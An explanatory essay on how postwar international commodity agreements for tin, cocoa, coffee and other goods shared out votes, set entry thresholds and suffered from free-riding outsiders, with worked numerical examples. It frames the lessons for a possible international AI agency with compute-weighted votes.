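# Large producers and consumers that stayed outside international commodity agreements, and what this suggests for an AI agency with compute-weighted votes

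## How commodity agreements shared out votes and managed prices

An international commodity agreement is a treaty between governments of producing and consuming countries to manage the market in one commodity. Between 1949 and 1999, governments ran such agreements for wheat, sugar, tin, coffee, cocoa and natural rubber. Members voted in a council, with votes shared out largely in proportion to their trade. Most agreements could use a store of the commodity, a limit on exports, or both to move the world price. Joining was voluntary, and some of the largest producers and consumers stayed out.

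### Why governments made these treaties

Raw materials have unusually unstable prices because supply and demand react slowly. A coffee tree, for example, takes three to five years to begin bearing and then bears for another 25 to 40. Most of the grower's costs lie in buying and clearing the land and planting, so he will generally harvest the crop whatever the price, and production does not fall when the price does. Bilder, a State Department lawyer who had helped to draft the 1962 coffee treaty, estimated in *The International Coffee Agreement* that a one-cent drop in the price cost Latin America about $45 million a year in foreign exchange. At the time, coffee brought in close to half of Brazil's foreign exchange and more than two-thirds of Colombia's. A government that depends that heavily on one price cannot plan very far ahead, which is why, according to the South Centre (2013), an organisation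 of developing countries, steadier commodity prices came to look vital for development.

Before the Second World War, producers mostly dealt with the problem among themselves. The tin control scheme of 1931, for example, was an agreement between four producing governments. When its buffer stock drew criticism, some of it from the US Congress, the scheme's committee invited consumers to send an advisory panel without votes. *International Commodity Agreements* (1975), a study by the U.S. International Trade Commission for the US Senate, describes the episode.

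The *Havana Charter for an International Trade Organization* set new rules for commodity agreements in 1948. The charter never came into force and the organization was never created, but later commodity treaties followed the rules in its chapter on commodities. Governments could set up a control agreement only where they found a burdensome surplus, or widespread unemployment, that the market would not correct in time. An agreement could run for at most five years before renewal. Above all, importing countries had to have an adequate part in it and together hold as many votes as the exporters. Including importers distinguishes a commodity agreement from a cartel such as OPEC, whose members are all producers.

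Importers joined in the hope of steadier prices, and many had colonial or commercial ties to the producers, as Mallory (1990) points out in *Conduct Unbecoming*, a legal history of the tin agreement. The United States also joined the coffee agreement because it wanted political stability in Central America.

The World Bank's *Commodity Markets Outlook* (2025) reviews the whole series. Leaving aside a cocoa agreement of 1964 that lasted a single year, the agreements with power over the market were these:

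| Commodity | Years | Main tools |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 1949–71 | Contracts to buy and sell within a price range |
| Sugar | 1953–84 | Export quotas |
| Tin | 1956–85 (treaty concluded in 1954) | Buffer stock and export quotas |
| Coffee | 1962–89 | Export quotas |
| Cocoa | 1972–93 | Buffer stock and export quotas |
| Natural rubber | 1979–99 | Buffer stock |

The treaties influenced prices for less time than their dates suggest. Sugar's export quotas lapsed in 1961, and the next set expired at the end of 1973. The coffee agreement in force in 1975 had no economic provisions. During such periods, the organisations did little more than collect statistics and prepare for the next negotiation.

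The wheat agreements worked differently from the other agreements. Importing members promised to buy stated quantities at no less than a minimum price, and exporting members promised to supply stated quantities at no more than a maximum price. Between those limits, the market was free. This worked while the United States and Canada, which often accounted for two-thirds of world wheat exports, were willing to hold large stocks at home. Under the 1967 agreement, when governments would no longer hold such stocks, prices fell below the minimum, and the agreement had no way to enforce it.

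### The buffer stock

A buffer stock is a store of the commodity that the agreement's manager adds to when the price is low and sells from when it is high. The first tin agreement began in 1956 with a floor price of £640 a ton, the lowest price it undertook to defend, and a ceiling of £880. The manager had to buy at the floor and sell at the ceiling. He could also buy in the bottom third of the range (£640 to £720) and sell in the top third (£800 to £880), but in the middle third he had to stay out of the market unless the International Tin Council, the agreement's governing body, specially authorised him to act.

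Suppose the price falls to the floor and the manager buys 1,000 tons for £640,000. His buying takes tin off the market and holds the price up. When demand recovers and the price reaches the ceiling, he sells the same 1,000 tons for £880,000, which holds the price down. He has made £240,000, less storage and interest, and has cash for the next slump. The scheme helped producers when prices were low and consumers when they were high, so over a full cycle it should have been roughly neutral between them. Mallory gives this as one reason consuming countries accepted it.

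All of this assumes that the price swings around a level that holds steady or rises. Suppose instead that the long-run price falls, and that the manager starts with £6.4 million and no tin. When the price drops to £640 a ton, he spends all his money on 10,000 tons. But the mines still produce more tin than users want at that price, so it slides towards £500. At £500 his stock is worth £5 million, so he can sell it only at a loss, and selling would push the price down further. Lowering the whole range to follow the market doesn't help much, because he would also need cash to defend a floor of £500, and he has only tin.

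Missing a rising trend does far less harm than missing a falling one. The economist Christopher Rogers compared the two errors in *The International Tin Market and Public Policy* (1990). A manager who is slow to notice a rising trend sells all his tin and can't stop the price from going above the ceiling. Consumers may be annoyed, but the agreement has cash in the bank and is solvent. This is roughly what happened in the early years of the tin agreements, which made money for their members. If the manager is slow to notice a falling trend, he ends up with a warehouse full of tin and has to rely on export limits or borrowing. The tin default of 1985 followed years of both.

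The stock's size set another limit. The first tin agreement authorised the equivalent of 25,000 metric tons, and the next three authorised 20,000. Only producing members had to pay for it. Consumer governments had an equal say in the council but were unwilling to share the cost of the metal, and only France and the Netherlands made voluntary contributions under the fourth agreement. The cocoa agreement instead raised money through a levy on exports. By 1975 the levy had brought in more than $55 million, but none of it had been spent on cocoa because the price had been above the ceiling since the agreement took effect.

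### The export quota

An export quota limits how much each exporting member may sell abroad in a given period. The council estimates how much importers will want at the target price, divides that amount among the exporters, and tightens or loosens the quotas as the price moves. People drink nearly as much coffee when it gets more expensive, so a modest cut in supply can raise the price a lot.

A quota needs no cash fund, but exporters bear the cost of holding what they may not sell. By Bilder's figures, producing countries had about 58 million bags of coffee available for export in the coffee year 1961–62, just before the long-term agreement, and shipped about 45 million. Brazil accounted for nearly 12 million of the 13 million bags left over. The largest exporter was therefore already holding back most of the surplus, and the new agreement was largely an attempt to get the others to limit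 their exports too. Importing members helped enforce it by refusing other members' coffee if it had no certificate of origin.

The tin agreement used both export quotas and a buffer stock, but the quotas made it harder for the buffer stock to hold prices down. When quotas were in force at the bottom of the price range, the manager did not need to buy much tin to defend the floor, so he had little to sell when the price later reached the ceiling. The record to 1975 fits this account. The price had fallen below the floor only once, briefly, in September 1958, but it had risen above the ceiling in 1961, from 1963 to 1966, and again in 1973 and 1974. Producers could accept this because they cared most about the floor. Consumers had less reason to, and Rogers counts the use of export controls among the main quarrels between the two sides.

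It is hard to say whether the tools made prices steadier overall. The World Bank compared years with and without agreements and found smaller price movements under the agreements for tin and wheat, larger ones for sugar, and little difference for coffee, cocoa and rubber. But comparing periods cannot separate the agreements' effects from whatever else was happening in those markets, and the 1970s in particular were turbulent for nearly every commodity.

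### Two blocs of 1,000 votes

The Havana Charter required only that importers and exporters have equal total votes. The agreements then divided each total according to members' weight in the market. In the tin council, producing members held 1,000 votes and consuming members another 1,000, and each country's portion followed its share of its group's production or consumption. Under the fourth tin agreement, which began in 1971, Malaysia, Bolivia, Indonesia and Thailand had 870 of the producers' votes, while Japan, West Germany and the United Kingdom had 462 of the consumers' votes. The 1975 cocoa agreement had the same two blocs of 1,000 (Gesetzblatt der DDR, East Germany's law gazette, 1977). Wheat had them too, but its votes followed the quantities each country had guaranteed to buy or sell.

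Share-weighted votes departed from ordinary diplomatic practice. In the trade organization that the charter proposed, every member would have had one vote. Bilder regarded weighted voting as a real concession of sovereignty, and thought governments were more willing to make it in economic treaties than in political ones.

The blocs mattered because the councils counted exporters' and importers' votes separately. The 1980 cocoa agreement (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981) defined a simple distributed majority as a majority of the votes cast by exporting members and a majority of those cast by importing members. More important decisions required a "special vote", meaning two-thirds of the votes cast in each group, from at least half of the members present and voting. Decisions on tin had similar thresholds, ranging from a simple majority to a distributed two-thirds majority.

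If all 1,000 exporter votes favoured raising the floor price and the importers split 600 to 400, the proposal would have 1,600 of the 2,000 votes, or 80 percent. It would pass under a simple distributed majority but fail under a rule requiring two-thirds in each group, because 600 is less than two-thirds of the importers' votes. Under the vote shares in the fourth tin agreement, Japan, West Germany and the United Kingdom could have blocked any such decision by voting together. Neither group could outvote the other on the price, and within each group a large trader had much more influence than a small one.

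A country's council votes reflected its weight among the members, but the price depended on everyone who bought or sold, including countries outside the agreement. When the first tin agreement took effect, its producing members mined about 90 percent of the non-communist world's tin, but its consuming members used only about 40 percent. Those consumers still held all 1,000 consumer votes, because the shares of countries that stayed out went to those that joined. The World Bank estimates that members of the post-war agreements other than wheat produced about 65 percent of world output on average, compared with about 20 percent for wheat.

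The main outsiders were Brazil and China in tin, Côte d'Ivoire in the cocoa agreement of 1980, the European Community in sugar, and the United States in cocoa and in every tin agreement but the fifth. Each had a large share of world production or consumption and no obligation to follow the rules. How far their absence caused the agreements to fail matters for proposals for an AI agency, an international body to set or verify rules for advanced AI. No such agency with compute-weighted votes exists. If governments created one and weighted members' votes by their frontier compute (the advanced chips and data centres used to train and run the most capable AI models), countries with a large share of that compute could also stay outside, and the votes would not reflect their power.

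## How votes and entry thresholds treated absent countries

The 1980 cocoa agreement divided all the votes among its members, however much cocoa absent countries traded. But its rule on entry into force counted absent countries in full, so one large exporter could keep the treaty from starting automatically by staying out. Côte d'Ivoire, by then the largest cocoa exporter, and the United States, the largest importer, both refused to join.

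### Members shared all the votes

Article 10 of the United Nations' *International Cocoa Agreement, 1980* (1981) divided 100 of the exporters' 1,000 votes equally among all exporting members. The other 900 went to the larger exporters in proportion to their average exports over the latest four cocoa years with final figures. An annex listed them: nine countries that each exported at least 10,000 metric tons of ordinary ("bulk") cocoa a year. No member could hold more than 300 votes, and the other members shared any excess. The council had to redistribute the votes whenever a country joined or left.

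The council divided the 900 votes among the larger exporters that had joined, in proportion to their exports. It did not count absent countries' exports.

Annex D of the treaty, reprinted in the Irish Treaty Series (2007), lists average exports from 1975/76 to 1978/79 for the nine larger exporters. Ghana had 26.35 percent of their combined total, Côte d'Ivoire 22.52, Brazil 19.93, Nigeria 16.87, Cameroon 8.02, the Dominican Republic 2.35, Malaysia 1.71, Togo 1.36 and Mexico 0.89.

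The number of exporting members also matters, because 100 votes were divided equally among them. The Tractatenblad (1981), the Dutch treaty gazette, lists the governments that had joined by 1 August 1981, when the agreement took effect. Fifteen were from cocoa-exporting countries, and the example assumes that all fifteen were exporting members. Brazil, Cameroon, Ghana, Mexico and Nigeria were the five larger exporters. The other ten, including Ecuador, Papua New Guinea and Samoa, received only their share of the 100 equal votes.

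If Côte d'Ivoire joins as a sixteenth exporting member, each member gets 6 equal votes (100 divided by 16, rounded), which leaves 904 to share by exports. Ghana's exports are 27.9 percent of the six larger members' total, so it gets another 252 votes, for 258 in all. If Côte d'Ivoire stays out, each of the fifteen members gets 7 equal votes, which leaves 895. Ghana's exports are the same, but they are now 36.6 percent of the larger members' total. That would give Ghana 334 votes in all, so the cap cuts it to 300 and the remaining 34 go to the other larger members.

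| Exporting member | Votes with Côte d'Ivoire inside | Votes with Côte d'Ivoire outside |
|---|---|---|
| Ghana | 258 | 300 (capped) |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 221 | – |
| Brazil | 196 | 269 |
| Nigeria | 167 | 229 |
| Cameroon | 83 | 113 |
| Mexico | 15 | 19 |
| Ten small exporters together | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Côte d'Ivoire's 221 votes therefore pass to its competitors, mostly to Brazil and Nigeria because the cap limits Ghana's gain. Ghana and Brazil together have 454 votes when Côte d'Ivoire is a member, so they need an ally to win a majority of the exporters' votes. Without Côte d'Ivoire they have 569, enough to settle the exporters' side of any ordinary decision between them.

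The council's votes differed from these because Article 10 called for the latest four years and trade was shifting quickly. Between 1975/76 and 1978/79, Ghana's exports fell from 404,000 to 240,000 metric tons, while Côte d'Ivoire's rose from 214,000 to 325,000. But the result is stronger using 1978/79 exports alone. No country would reach the cap with Côte d'Ivoire in the agreement, while both Brazil and Ghana would reach it with Côte d'Ivoire outside it.

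The same thing happened among the importers, who again shared 100 votes equally and divided the rest according to average imports over three years. The European Economic Community could cast the combined votes of its ten member states on matters within its powers, and the 300-vote cap applied to each state separately. Based on the treaty's import figures, if the United States had joined, the Community would have had about 528 of the importers' 1,000 votes and the United States about 244. Without the United States, the Community had about 705. The American refusal therefore gave the Community more than the two-thirds of importers' votes needed for a special vote, such as one to change the price range, although at least half the members voting also had to agree.

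The treaty tried to prevent any single country from blocking council decisions. A member with 300 votes was just short of the third it needed to defeat a special vote when every member voted. If a few members did defeat a proposal, the council could vote again, and the proposal passed if only one exporter or one importer still opposed it by the third vote. Amendments to the treaty, however, needed the support of members with 85 percent of the votes in each group, so a single country with more than 150 votes could block one.

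Exporters and importers each paid half of the organisation's administrative costs and divided their half in line with their votes, according to the French government's bill to approve the treaty, the Sénat's *Projet de loi autorisant l'approbation de l'Accord international de 1980 sur le cacao* (1982). The members that took over an absent country's votes therefore also took over its share of these costs. They gained no control over its cocoa, because the council's decisions bound only members.

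### One refusal could block automatic entry

Article 66 set the entry threshold. Before the treaty could take effect, it had to be joined by at least five exporting countries with 80 percent of the exports in Annex D, and by importing countries with 70 percent of the imports in Annex E. Both annexes covered countries whether or not they joined. So although a country that stayed out was excluded from the voting formula, its trade still counted in the totals for the entry threshold, which made the threshold harder to meet.

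The treaty could meet the threshold in two ways by 31 May 1981. It would enter into force definitively if governments with the required shares had completed ratification or an equivalent step. Otherwise it could enter into force provisionally, in which case the count also included governments that had only notified the United Nations that they would apply the treaty while their parliaments considered it. Provisional entry made it easier to count governments that were slow to ratify, but it required the same percentages, so a government's refusal to join was still as much of an obstacle.

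Côte d'Ivoire refused to join because the treaty allowed automatic cuts in the minimum price. It accounted for 22.52 percent of exports, so even if the other eight exporters in Annex D had all joined in time, they would have reached only 77.48 percent, short of the 80 percent threshold. Ghana, with 26.35 percent, could also have blocked the treaty alone. Brazil's share was slightly too small to do so, because the other exporters had 80.07 percent without it. The Dominican Republic, Malaysia and Togo had not joined either, so the treaty covered only 72.06 percent of exports.

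The United States refused because it thought the minimum price was too high and the provision for cutting it too weak. Its 22.54 percent share of imports was almost the same as Côte d'Ivoire's share of exports, but the threshold for importers was only 70 percent, so the other listed importers, with 77.46 percent, could have met it without the United States. However, those in the Tractatenblad's list that had acted by 31 May add up to only 47.11 percent. Adding the United States would have brought the total to 69.65 percent, still just below the threshold.

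Apart from the United States, the largest importer missing at the deadline was West Germany, which had 12.97 percent of imports and did not send its notification until 26 June. Finland, Hungary and Argentina were also late. By 1 August, all four had sent their notifications, and coverage of imports had risen to 61.94 percent. The main importers still absent, besides the United States, were Japan (2.64 percent), Poland (2.36), Canada (1.95), Spain (1.59), Australia (1.28) and Austria (1.09). Together, the first four would have lifted the total above 70 percent.

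Côte d'Ivoire's refusal was therefore enough to prevent the treaty from entering into force automatically. If Côte d'Ivoire had joined, the export share would have reached 94.58 percent, but the importers would still have kept the treaty from starting on time.

### The governments present could go ahead

Under paragraph 3 of Article 66, if the thresholds had not been met by 31 May, the UN Secretary-General had to call a meeting of the governments that had ratified the treaty or had agreed to apply it provisionally. Those governments could put it into force among themselves, provisionally or definitively, in whole or in part. The paragraph set no minimum share of trade.

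A British minister told the House of Commons on 9 June 1981 that the treaty had too little support to start automatically and that a conference would follow (Hansard, 1981). The governments met in Geneva on 29 and 30 June, without Côte d'Ivoire or the United States, and decided to apply the whole treaty provisionally from 1 August.

The Community almost stayed out. Some of its governments had reservations, and at first it could not accept the Geneva decision. The French government told its parliament that French pressure had helped persuade the others, and that the Community's participation was settled only on 1 August, the day the treaty took effect. The Community accounted for 45.10 percent of listed imports. Without it, the treaty would have covered less than 17 percent of imports, and Article 66 would not have stopped the remaining governments from going ahead.

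France said the agreement covered 72 percent of exports and 61 percent of imports, and expected it to work satisfactorily on that basis. But France had pushed hard for the treaty and was asking its parliament to approve it, so its optimism is not strong evidence. The export figure was also out of date because it came from four-year averages, which understated the share of the fastest-growing exporter, the one that stayed outside. On 1978/79 exports alone, the larger exporters in the agreement had 65.7 percent of the nine countries' total.

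The 1980 cocoa agreement was only ever applied provisionally. The United Nations' record of its status, *Accord international de 1980 sur le cacao*, shows that it was extended twice and expired on 30 September 1986. According to the United Nations' *International Cocoa Agreement, 1975*, the previous treaty entered into force provisionally in October 1976 and definitively in November 1978. It expired on 31 March 1980, so no cocoa agreement was in force for the sixteen months before the 1980 agreement began.

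### Tin in 1982 and cocoa again in 2012

The tin agreement that followed a year later had a lower threshold for provisional entry. Article 55 of the *International Tin Agreement (Sixth)* required 80 percent of listed production and 80 percent of listed consumption for definitive entry, but only 65 percent of each for provisional entry. A country therefore needed more than 35 percent of production or consumption to block a provisional start alone. Only Malaysia, with 35.15 percent of production, had that much. If governments missed the lower threshold too, those that had accepted the treaty could meet and put it into force among themselves, as under the cocoa agreement.

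The sixth tin agreement fell short of its provisional threshold of 65 percent on the consumers' side. The United States and the Soviet Union, which had belonged to the fifth agreement, declined to join. They accounted for 26.91 and 9.09 percent of listed consumption, so the remaining consumers could reach 64 percent at most. If only one of the two had stayed out, the others could still have met the threshold. The consumers that took part, mainly the European Community and Japan, accounted for 49.02 percent.

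Producers came much closer to the definitive threshold. Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Australia had exactly 79 percent of listed production, one point short of it and well above the provisional threshold. Bolivia, with 15.61 percent, was the largest absent producer. The governments that had accepted the treaty met in Geneva in June 1982 and brought it into force provisionally on 1 July, according to a note in the United Nations' registered copy, *Sixth International Tin Agreement* (1982). Because some countries stayed out, the buffer stock was also smaller than negotiators had planned.

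The tin council redistributed votes much as the cocoa council did. It gave each producer five votes, divided the rest according to production, and recalculated the shares whenever membership changed. Based on the treaty's percentages, Malaysia would have had about 341 of the producers' 1,000 votes if all nine listed producers had joined. With only four as members, it would have had about 441.

The tin percentages also overstated coverage, because the lists left out some important countries. China does not appear on either list, although the British Department of Industry's *Briefing for the House of Commons Select Committee on Industry and Trade* (1982) ranked it the fifth-largest consumer. Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand had 73 percent of listed production, but by the department's figures they mined only about 54 percent of the world's tin. A treaty could therefore have met its entry threshold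 with much of the market still outside it.

Thirty years later, governments used the same procedure for the 2010 cocoa agreement. Côte d'Ivoire was a member this time, but coverage of exports was much lower. The treaty again required 80 percent of exports but lowered the importers' threshold to 60 percent. By 18 September 2012, six exporting countries with 43.17 percent of exports and importers with 54.90 percent of imports had accepted it, according to the *Report of the meeting convened pursuant to article 57, paragraph 3* (2012) by UNCTAD, the UN body that sponsors commodity negotiations. The next day, governments meeting in London unanimously decided to start the treaty provisionally on 1 October.

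| Agreement | Threshold for automatic entry (exports or production / imports or consumption) | Coverage at the start, by the treaty's own lists |
|---|---|---|
| Cocoa, 1980 | 80% / 70% | 72.06% / 61.94% |
| Tin, sixth agreement | 80% / 80% definitive; 65% / 65% provisional | 79.00% / 49.02% |
| Cocoa, 2010 | 80% / 60% | 43.17% / 54.90% (18 September 2012) |

The 43 percent figure is less alarming than it looks, because most of the exporters missing in 2012 were slow to ratify rather than unwilling. Brazil, Indonesia and Cameroon had signed and told the meeting that they would try to finish ratifying soon, and Nigeria said it wanted to remain a member. The International Cocoa Organization expected exporting members eventually to account for over 95 percent of world output, but importing members to stay at about 55 percent of imports, still too low for definitive entry (ICCO, *The International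 Cocoa Agreement 2010 enters into force*, 2012). The absences also mattered less because the cocoa agreements had long since abandoned price control. A buffer stock has to deal with the whole market from its first day, but a statistical and consultative body can start with half its members missing and wait for the rest.

### A veto or a weak start

A high entry threshold protects the governments that join first. A cocoa exporter in the 1980 agreement took on a levy of one US cent per pound and agreed to be bound by the council's decisions. These duties made sense if most of its competitors accepted them too. With an 80 percent threshold, a government could ratify early knowing that the treaty would not automatically take effect with only a handful of members.

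The drawback is that a large country gets a veto, and which countries had one depended on the treaty's lists of exports and imports. Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire could each block automatic entry but Brazil could not, although its share was less than three percentage points below Côte d'Ivoire's, on figures that were already several years old. Concessions may also fail to bring such countries in. According to the French government, the United States took a very active part in the cocoa negotiations and won several points in the final text, but still refused to join.

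Allowing willing governments to go ahead removes the veto without forcing anyone to join. Each government at the meeting can see who has joined before it commits itself, so it knows more than it did when it signed. The Community used that second chance to hesitate for a month in 1981. In 2012, UNCTAD could not list Gabon and Guinea among the countries adopting the decision because their delegates were not at the meeting to agree to it.

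Still, governments make this choice after years of negotiating, when the alternative is often no treaty at all. The 1980 cocoa text had taken four conferences, and cocoa prices had been falling for months. Governments in that position are likely to accept coverage they would have rejected at the start. The drafters could have guarded against this by setting a minimum for the final meeting as well. A minimum of 65 percent on each side, the tin agreement's provisional threshold, would have stopped all three treaties in the table. The 1980 cocoa agreement fell short among importers, the tin agreement among consumers, and the 2010 cocoa agreement on both sides. Stopping the 2010 agreement would have been a poor result, because most of the missing exporters were on their way to joining. The other two agreements had to defend a price, and the minimum would have forced their governments to win over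 more importers and consumers or do without a treaty.

Going ahead without the large countries also gave those countries more to gain by refusing to join. If 80 percent had been an absolute requirement, Côte d'Ivoire would have had to choose between an agreement that included it and no agreement. Because the others could start alone, it could also stay outside while its competitors paid to support the price of cocoa.

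## Why a supported price rewards producers who stay outside

An agreement that raises the world price raises it for every seller. Members bring about the increase by exporting less or by buying up stock. An outsider gets the same price without doing either, and can sell as much as it likes. Economists call this free riding, and it costs members more as outsiders grow.

### What members have to give up

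Suppose producers sell 100 tons of a commodity, 90 from members and 10 from outsiders, and the members want to raise the price by 10 percent. If buyers' demand elasticity (the percentage fall in purchases for each 1 percent rise in price) is 0.3, they will buy 97 tons. If outsiders' supply elasticity is 1, their sales will rise by 10 percent, to 11 tons. That leaves 86 tons for the members, who have to cut their sales by 4 tons, or 4.4 percent.

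Now suppose members supply only 70 of the 100 tons. Buyers still take 97 tons at the higher price, but outsiders sell 33, which leaves 64 for the members. They have to cut 6 tons out of 70, or 8.6 percent.

The general formula follows from the same steps. Members can sell whatever buyers want minus whatever outsiders supply, which economists call the residual demand. Let e_D be the size of the demand elasticity, e_S the outsiders' supply elasticity, and s the members' share of world supply. When the price rises by 1 percent, buyers take e_D percent less of the world total. Outsiders, who supply a share of 1 − s, add (1 − s)·e_S percent of the world total. Members lose both amounts, and dividing by s expresses the loss as a percentage of their own sales:

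elasticity of the demand members face = (e_D + (1 − s)·e_S) / s

A lower s hurts members because more outside producers can expand and fewer members share the cut. The table uses the same elasticities and a 10 percent price rise.

| Members' share of world supply | Cut in members' sales | Change in members' revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.0% | +6.7% |
| 90% | 4.4% | +5.1% |
| 80% | 6.3% | +3.1% |
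| 70% | 8.6% | +0.6% |
| 60% | 11.7% | −2.8% |
| 50% | 16.0% | −7.6% |

Outsiders' revenue rises by 21 percent whatever the members' share, though they must pay to produce the extra tons. Members' revenue no longer rises once their share falls to about 68 percent. Below that share, members gain only if selling less cuts their production costs enough, which it won't if they keep producing and store the surplus.

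These elasticities are only illustrative, and the supply figure is high for a tree crop. *Impact of the International Coffee Agreement's Export Quota System* (Akiyama and Varangis, 1989) estimated demand and supply elasticities for coffee in a World Bank model. The demand elasticity was between about 0.1 and 0.5 for most importing countries. Supply responded slowly, with an elasticity two years after a price change of 0.03 in Brazil, 0.16 in Colombia and 0.55 in Côte d'Ivoire. After ten years, these elasticities were 0.36, 0.74 and 0.84.

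New mines also take years to open, so members can at first support a price with a smaller cut in output. If outsiders' supply elasticity is only 0.1, members with 70 percent of supply can raise the price by 10 percent by cutting their output 4.7 percent instead of 8.6 percent. By the time the new trees bear or the new mines open, the members have built their budgets around the higher price.

### The burden grows as outsiders expand

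At the supported price, buyers take 97 tons no matter who produces them, so members must sell one ton less for every extra ton outsiders sell. If outsiders expand from 11 tons to 33, members must cut their sales from 86 tons to 64 to keep the price where it was.

Brazil grew more than 85 percent of the world's coffee when it began restricting supply in 1905, according to the World Bank's *From cartels to cooperation in agriculture and metals markets*. Its programmes raised prices but encouraged production elsewhere, and its share had fallen sharply by the end of the 1930s. Private cartels have the same problem. *Endogenous cartel formation with heterogeneous firms* (Bos and Harrington, 2010) describes a vitamin B1 cartel whose share of the world market fell from 70 to 52 percent in three years as Chinese producers expanded. With the illustrative elasticities above, a cartel that lost that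 much of the market would have to cut its output by 15 percent, rather than 8.6 percent, to raise the price by 10 percent.

A buffer stock doesn't avoid the problem. If members don't limit their output, the higher price encourages them to produce more too. With a supply elasticity of 1 everywhere, world output rises to 110 tons while buyers take 97, so the manager has to buy 13 tons every year he holds the price up. Members pay for all 13 tons, including those that offset outsiders' extra sales. In *Safeguarding food security in volatile global markets* (edited by Prakash, 2011), the economist Christopher Gilbert says producers' weak incentive to cut output under a buffer stock was a major reason the cocoa and tin agreements added export controls.

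In principle, selling from a buffer stock at the ceiling holds the price down and so offsets some of the gain to outside producers. But the tin agreements kept the price above the floor much more reliably than they kept it below the ceiling, so outside producers retained most of the benefit.

### When leaving pays and when joining pays

*On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) explains why firms would join a cartel even though outsiders do better, using a model of an industry with identical firms. Some of the firms form a cartel and choose the price that maximises their joint profit. The rest take that price as given and produce until making one more unit would cost as much as it sells for. Outsiders always earn more than members because they sell at the same price without restricting their output. The economist George Stigler noticed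 the same thing about mergers in 1950, writing that a promoter gets "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation" from each firm.

But a firm that leaves also lowers the price, because the remaining members control less of the supply. d'Aspremont and colleagues therefore called a cartel stable if it passes two tests:

- No member would earn more by leaving, once the price has fallen in response.
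- No outsider would earn more by joining, once the price has risen in response.

"On the Stability of Collusive Price Leadership" (1983) proves that with a finite number of identical firms, some stable cartel always exists. A cartel can start with one member and add firms for as long as the next one gains by joining. This process must stop, at the latest when every firm is in. When it stops, no outsider wants to join, and the last firm to join doesn't want to leave. With infinitely many tiny firms, no cartel is stable, because one firm's exit has no effect on the price.

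The stable cartel may be very small. In the worked example, it has three members, whether the industry has four firms or four hundred. The table applies the example's demand and cost curves to an industry of ten firms, with each firm's profit under full competition set at 100.

| Members | Price above competitive level | Each member's profit | Each outsider's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 101.0 | 102.0 |
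| 3 | 2.3% | 102.3 | 104.7 |
| 4 | 4.2% | 104.2 | 108.5 |
| 9 | 25.4% | 125.4 | 157.2 |
| 10 | 33.3% | 133.3 | – |

A cartel of three is stable because a member's profit would fall from 102.3 to 102.0 if it left, and an outsider's would fall from 104.7 to 104.2 if it joined. All ten firms would earn far more in a cartel of ten. But staying outside becomes more profitable as an agreement raises the price, so any one of the ten could then raise its profit from 133.3 to 157.2 by leaving.

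Governments aren't identical firms, and both tests assume that when one producer joins or leaves, no other producer does. Bos and Harrington dropped the assumption of equal size and modelled firms that compete repeatedly with different capacities. Outsiders price just below the cartel and sell everything they can produce, while members sell less than they could. A firm that joins raises the price but has to cut its own sales. A small firm would raise the price too little to make up for the lost sales, so it stays out. If joining is profitable for one firm, it is also profitable for every larger one.

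The residual-demand formula gives a similar result. Suppose every member cuts sales by 5 percent and stores what it doesn't sell, with elasticities again of 0.3 and 1. The gains below are percentages of the producer's original revenue, after subtracting the cost of any extra output but not the cost of storage.

| Producer's share of world supply | Other members' share | Gain if it stays out | Gain if it joins |
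|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 11.9% | 6.5% |
| 30% | 60% | 4.4% | 5.7% |

The small producer does much better outside the agreement, but the large one does slightly better inside, because if it stayed out, the same 5 percent cut would raise the price by only 4.3 percent instead of 11.3 percent. Storage costs could easily exceed this gain.

A large producer has a much stronger reason to join if the others would abandon the agreement without it. It would then gain nothing by staying out, so a 5.7 percent gain from joining is attractive. An entry threshold that governments couldn't bypass, unlike the one in the 1980 cocoa agreement, would put a large exporter in this position.

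### Newcomers want volume and incumbents want price

Producers also differ in their costs. A low-cost newcomer can make money at a modest price and earns more by selling more. A high-cost incumbent has little room to expand, and a fall in the price could close its mines or farms. If both must cut sales by the same percentage, the newcomer loses more because it gives up a larger profit on each ton. In theory, members could pay the newcomer to sell less, but the commodity agreements had no way of sharing profits between members. Gilbert argues that this is why low-cost producers were often the least committed to export controls.

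According to Rogers, the highest-cost tin producers in the 1970s had costs three times those of the lowest-cost producers. The supported price kept high-cost mines open in Bolivia and elsewhere, while export controls discouraged investment in new mines.

Akiyama and Varangis found the same division among the members of the coffee agreement. They projected each country's export earnings for 1990 to 2000 with and without quotas, assuming that governments passed world prices on to growers much as before. Indonesia, a low-cost grower, would earn about $4.6 billion with quotas and $6.5 billion without them, in 1985 dollars. Côte d'Ivoire, a high-cost grower, would earn $4.9 billion with quotas and $3.9 billion without. Brazil would be about 7 percent worse off without quotas. It could export more, but it was so large that the extra exports would push down the price of all the coffee it sold.

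Governments care about risk as well as average earnings. In a later article, *The Impact of the International Coffee Agreement*, Akiyama and Varangis (1990) found that quotas had reduced most small exporters' export revenues but also their risk. Most of these countries still gained from the lower risk. The residual-demand formula leaves this benefit out.

A country's interest can change as its industry matures. Colombia resisted supply controls for years because it wanted to expand. Once its coffee industry was well established, its coffee regions came to care more about the price, and it joined the 1962 agreement. Not every outsider is a low-cost producer that wants to sell more. Côte d'Ivoire stayed out of the 1980 cocoa agreement because of its automatic price cuts, and Bolivia, a high-cost producer, stayed out of the sixth tin agreement.

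### Quotas based on past exports

Governments usually divided export quotas according to past exports. The figures were available and hard to dispute, but the method penalised countries whose exports were growing. Suppose three countries each exported 100,000 tons last year, and the agreement gives each a quota of 95 percent of its average exports over the past four years. The first country's exports have been growing by 10 percent a year, the second's have been steady, and the third's have been shrinking by 10 percent a year.

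| Exporter | Four-year average (tons) | Quota (tons) | Could export this year (tons) | Exports lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing | 87,200 | 82,800 | 110,000 | 25% |
| Steady | 100,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 | 5% |
| Shrinking | 117,900 | 112,000 | 90,000 | none |

Under the same rule, the growing country gives up a quarter of its possible exports, while the shrinking one gives up nothing. The price would have to rise by about a third for the growing country to earn as much as it would by selling everything at the old price. It would earn even more by staying out and selling everything at the higher price.

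An agreement can offer a larger quota to a country whose exports are growing, but if the total is fixed, every extra ton must come from another member. Members whose exports are shrinking also have votes, and they have little reason to give up quota they may want later. By the late 1980s, one of the main complaints of consuming countries was that coffee quotas were divided too inflexibly.

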